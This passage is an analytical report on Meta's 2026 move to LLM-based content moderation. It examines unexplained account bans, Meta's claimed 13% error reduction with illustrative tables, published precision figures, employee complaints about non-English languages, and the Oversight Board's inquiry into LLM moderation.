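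The arrangement is therefore closer to the design in which an LLM checks a flagged post against a rule and can overturn the flag than it is to classify-then-explain. It is harder to establish whether it also produces better reasons. The table lists what Meta said in March about each step.

| Step | Who or what does it, according to Meta |
|---|---|
| Second look at a flagged post | Increasingly AI, with people for the most complex and high-impact decisions |
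| Reason given to the user | A support assistant makes it "easier to see why your content was taken down" |
| Appeal against the removal of a post | Users can appeal, but Meta does not specify who decides |
| Appeal against the loss of an account | People make the final decision |
| Report to law enforcement | People |

The support assistant is a chatbot on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has not made clear whether it displays a reason that the enforcement system recorded or writes one when the user asks. If it writes one, it would be explaining a decision it had no part in, and would have the same weakness as GPT-4o in MoMoE. Meta also does not appear to have disclosed whether the LLM that judges a post writes out its reasons before deciding, or whether users ever see those reasons.

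It is also unclear whether LLMs decide appeals against post removals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta said in March it would have AI handle appeals, but neither of Meta's March pages states this. heise reports that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' decisions in past appeals, but a model can learn from those decisions without deciding appeals itself.

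Meta has promised a text box to EU users who appeal. An explanation such as "I was quoting him" is useful only if the person or system reading it can understand the point and restore the post. In the EU, qualified staff must at least supervise that decision.

### Bans without a stated reason

In July the New York Times described several people who had lost their accounts by mistake. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged their accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused to restore the accounts and ruled out another review. According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Meta never told her which post was the problem. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, lost her accounts over alleged child abuse material after hackers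 took them over.

Hanson's notice cited a rule but left out the facts, so she could deny committing fraud but had no specific post to defend. The woman on the bus would be in the same position if Meta told her only that she had broken its hateful conduct rules. She might not guess that the post about the bus was the cause.

Meta gave even less explanation in a later case. Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto, lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts on 24 September. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, Meta's only explanation for the loss of her Facebook account was that it "doesn't follow our rules". Minutes after she appealed, she learned that Meta had closed the case. She could reach only chatbots.

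Meta says people make the final decision on such appeals, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal within minutes, although a hurried reviewer could have issued one. The cases are weaker evidence about LLMs, because Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said its older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. None of the cases described here was about hate speech, and a newspaper's selection of wronged users can't show how common mistakes are. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals, but that doesn't show how common mistakes are either.

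The cases do show that some users get almost no reason for a decision, whichever tool made it. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has the same complaint. One of its members, Michael McConnell, described bans as "not only inexplicable: unexplained" in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes than humans

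As its main evidence for the change, Meta says that in tests its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes on average than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more real violations.

Both figures are relative, so their meaning depends on how good the human reviewers were. It also depends on what Meta counts as a mistake. Suppose a set of posts contains 1,200 violations, and human reviewers find 1,000, miss 200 and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. An LLM that finds 10% more violations would find 1,100. The table shows two results for the LLM that both fit "13% fewer mistakes".

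| | Violations found | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 90.9% |
| LLM, if only wrong removals count as mistakes | 1,100 | 100 | 87 | 92.7% |
| LLM, if missed violations count too | 1,100 | 100 | 161 | 87.2% |

In the second row, the LLM is better on every measure, though its precision is less than two points higher. In the third, total mistakes fall from 300 to 261, also a 13% drop, but the LLM removes 61% more harmless posts than the humans did. Meta's wording suggests the first meaning, which the company could confirm in one sentence.

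Meta says that before it uses a model, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers also decided which verdicts were wrong in this test, "humans" presumably means the ordinary reviewers, who have less experience and perhaps less time for each post. Part of the LLM's lead could then come from reviewers' working conditions.

Meta's estimates can depend heavily on how reviewers label the sampled content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that the estimated share of nudity and sexual content on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the sample. If such changes can raise an estimate by about half, they could easily hide or create a difference of 10% or 13%.

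Meta has also begun to use AI to measure how common violations are. If the AI that measures violations and the AI that removes posts both mistake a quotation for an attack, the removal of the post about the bus would go into the statistics as a success. Checking a random sample by hand would catch this, provided the reviewers can't see the AI's verdict.

The sample also matters because LLMs may do very well on blatant insults and badly on irony, so a test with many blatant insults would overstate their accuracy. In its statement, Meta does not describe the posts it used or give separate results for hate speech. The average improvement could come entirely from much better scam detection, while performance on hate speech stayed the same or got worse.

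It is also unclear which model the figures describe. The Financial Times reported them in June, Roberts repeated them in July, and Meta gave the same numbers in November as the result of its "latest tests". But around June, Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and it would be a coincidence if both models had the same scores.

### Correct removals since 2025

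Meta also publishes its precision, the share of all its removals that were correct. This reflects what users experience better than a test does, because it also includes the classifiers' mistakes. The latest figures are in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | More than 90% | More than 87% |
| End of the first half of 2026 | Around 91% | Around 92% |

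Precision did not fall while Meta was expanding its use of LLMs, and on Instagram it seems to have risen. This is evidence that the new systems did not cause a general collapse in quality. But Meta does not separate removals by LLMs from those by classifiers or people, so the improvement could have come from stricter thresholds. At 91% precision, about 90,000 of every million removals are still wrong.

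An average over a whole period can also hide a short failure. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. Such failures could matter more as a few models take over from many reviewers, because a faulty update to a shared model affects every post it judges until someone notices, whereas a tired reviewer's mistakes affect only one queue.

The only improvement that the 2026 report attributes to LLMs is a drop in the prevalence of nudity and sexual content on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers how common hateful conduct (Meta's term for hate speech) is, how much of it Meta acts on, how much Meta finds before users report it, and how many posts users appeal and Meta restores, but it does not include precision.

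The number of restored posts is a poor measure of accuracy because it includes only the mistakes Meta discovered, usually after someone appealed. If users stopped appealing because software closed their appeals within minutes, Meta would restore fewer posts and its moderation would look more accurate.

### What employees say about nuance and language

In November, Meta employees gave the Guardian a different account, which Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts they shouldn't. Mistakes have become harder to correct because so few people are left to review them. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that the teams no longer existed.

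The Financial Times' sources had made similar complaints in June. An insider said that the models removed or hid harmless posts and that such a fast change had too little oversight. Internal critics also said that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance, which Meta disputes.

Meta replied to the Guardian with the 13% and 10% figures and pointed out that users can appeal. It also said that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms, and called claims that it enforces them based on political affiliation or advocacy "baseless". The parts of the reply that Harrison Dupré quotes do not address the complaint about languages.

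The employees are anonymous and may fear for their jobs. They are also more likely to hear about failures than about posts a model judged correctly. Still, their account and Meta's figures could both be true, as an invented example shows.

| Language of the posts | Decisions | Mistakes by humans | Mistakes by the LLM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and other well-covered languages | 90,000 | 9,000 | 7,200 | −20% |
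| Less well-covered languages | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| All | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 | −13% |

Mistakes fall by exactly 13% overall, but rise by 50% for people who write in the second set of languages. An average can also hide a gap between the groups that posts mention, as it did for the models that missed hateful statements about women. Meta says it tests its systems for bias and fairness. Publishing this table with real numbers, for hate speech alone, would do much to settle the argument with its employees.

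The claim about 98% of people online describes which languages the systems can process, not how accurately they classify posts in each. Meta also says the systems can learn slang, code words and the meanings of emoji, and that it can add capacity in any language as needed. That would help in places where it never had enough reviewers. A model that makes more mistakes than a skilled Amharic-speaking reviewer may still be better than no reviewer. To find out, Meta would need to compare the LLM with whatever review it had in each language before.

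APC, a network of digital rights organisations, worries most about countries where online abuse has led to violence. Meta's systems could miss incitement there or remove the posts of people who report it, and the average figures do not rule out either failure.

### Notices that cite a rule

Keydar and colleagues argue that Meta increasingly writes its policies as rules, while AI enforcement works differently. The difference matters to users who receive a notice citing one of those rules.

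A rule forbids something specific, such as comparing people to vermin because of their religion. A broader standard, such as "do not dehumanise others", leaves more to judgement. Rules are easier to cite and contest than standards. The woman on the bus could contest the vermin rule by denying that the comparison was hers.

That answer assumes the system checked the parts of the rule. The Financial Times reported that Meta's models train on past decisions by human reviewers. Such a model learns to predict what reviewers would do, including where they departed from the written policy. If hurried reviewers often removed posts that quoted "vermin" to condemn it, the model could learn to do the same. The notice would cite the rule against dehumanising comparisons, though the rule as written might not cover the post.

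Human reviewers also depart from written rules, and a policy can't anticipate every post. These departures may even help users, if a model has learned from experienced reviewers to allow obvious jokes that a literal reading would forbid. But a user who receives a notice can dispute it only by citing the written policy.

Meta could measure how closely its models follow the policy by adding a sentence to it, such as "quoting an insult in order to condemn it is allowed", and running a model again on a set of flagged posts. If the model cleared the quotations, the written rule would have affected its verdicts. If nothing changed, the model's citation of the policy would reveal little about why a post came down. The same experiment with a definition that left out immigrants showed how literally one Chinese model applied it.

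In 2025 Meta described training models on its Community Standards, so its current models may well draw on both their text and past decisions. If so, the test could give different results for different rules, and Meta would learn which notices it can trust.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) responded within days of the March announcement in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the possibility of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less exposure to harmful material for reviewers, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that biases and invented output could do serious harm in a crisis. They urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

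On 4 June the Board decided its first case about a banned account. According to the Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, Meta was right to disable the account permanently because its owner had made severe threats of violence against a journalist, but the Board raised due process concerns about how Meta disables accounts. LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process* reports that the Board recommended a page where users could see their violations, penalties and options for appeal, and asked Meta to disclose when AI had been used in a decision. These recommendations do not bind Meta.

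A notice stating whether any person had read the post before its removal would be more useful to users than one disclosing only that AI took part. The AI disclosure would be easy to make and accurate, but users would learn little from it, because by the end of 2026 it could apply to nearly every post.

The Oversight Board opened a wider inquiry on 1 October with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board plans to publish guidance for all companies that use LLMs in moderation. It invited comments on how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how well LLMs handle languages with little training data. It also asked how companies should explain LLM decisions to users, run appeals and audit the systems.

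Unlike most outside researchers, the Board has had early access to Meta's LLM system as the company deploys it. That access is confidential, so the public can't yet tell whether the Board has seen error rates by language or knows how Meta generates its reasons. The Board's guidance will be more useful if Meta lets it report such details, so that readers don't have to take the Board's description of the system on trust, as they now do with Meta's.

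The Oversight Board's newest case, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), raises these questions about hate speech. The Board announced on 2 December that it will examine the disabling of an Instagram account whose name contained a racial slur and whose picture showed fascist and authoritarian leaders of twentieth-century Romania. A notice saying only that such an account "doesn't follow our rules" would leave its owner guessing whether the picture, the name or an old post was to blame.
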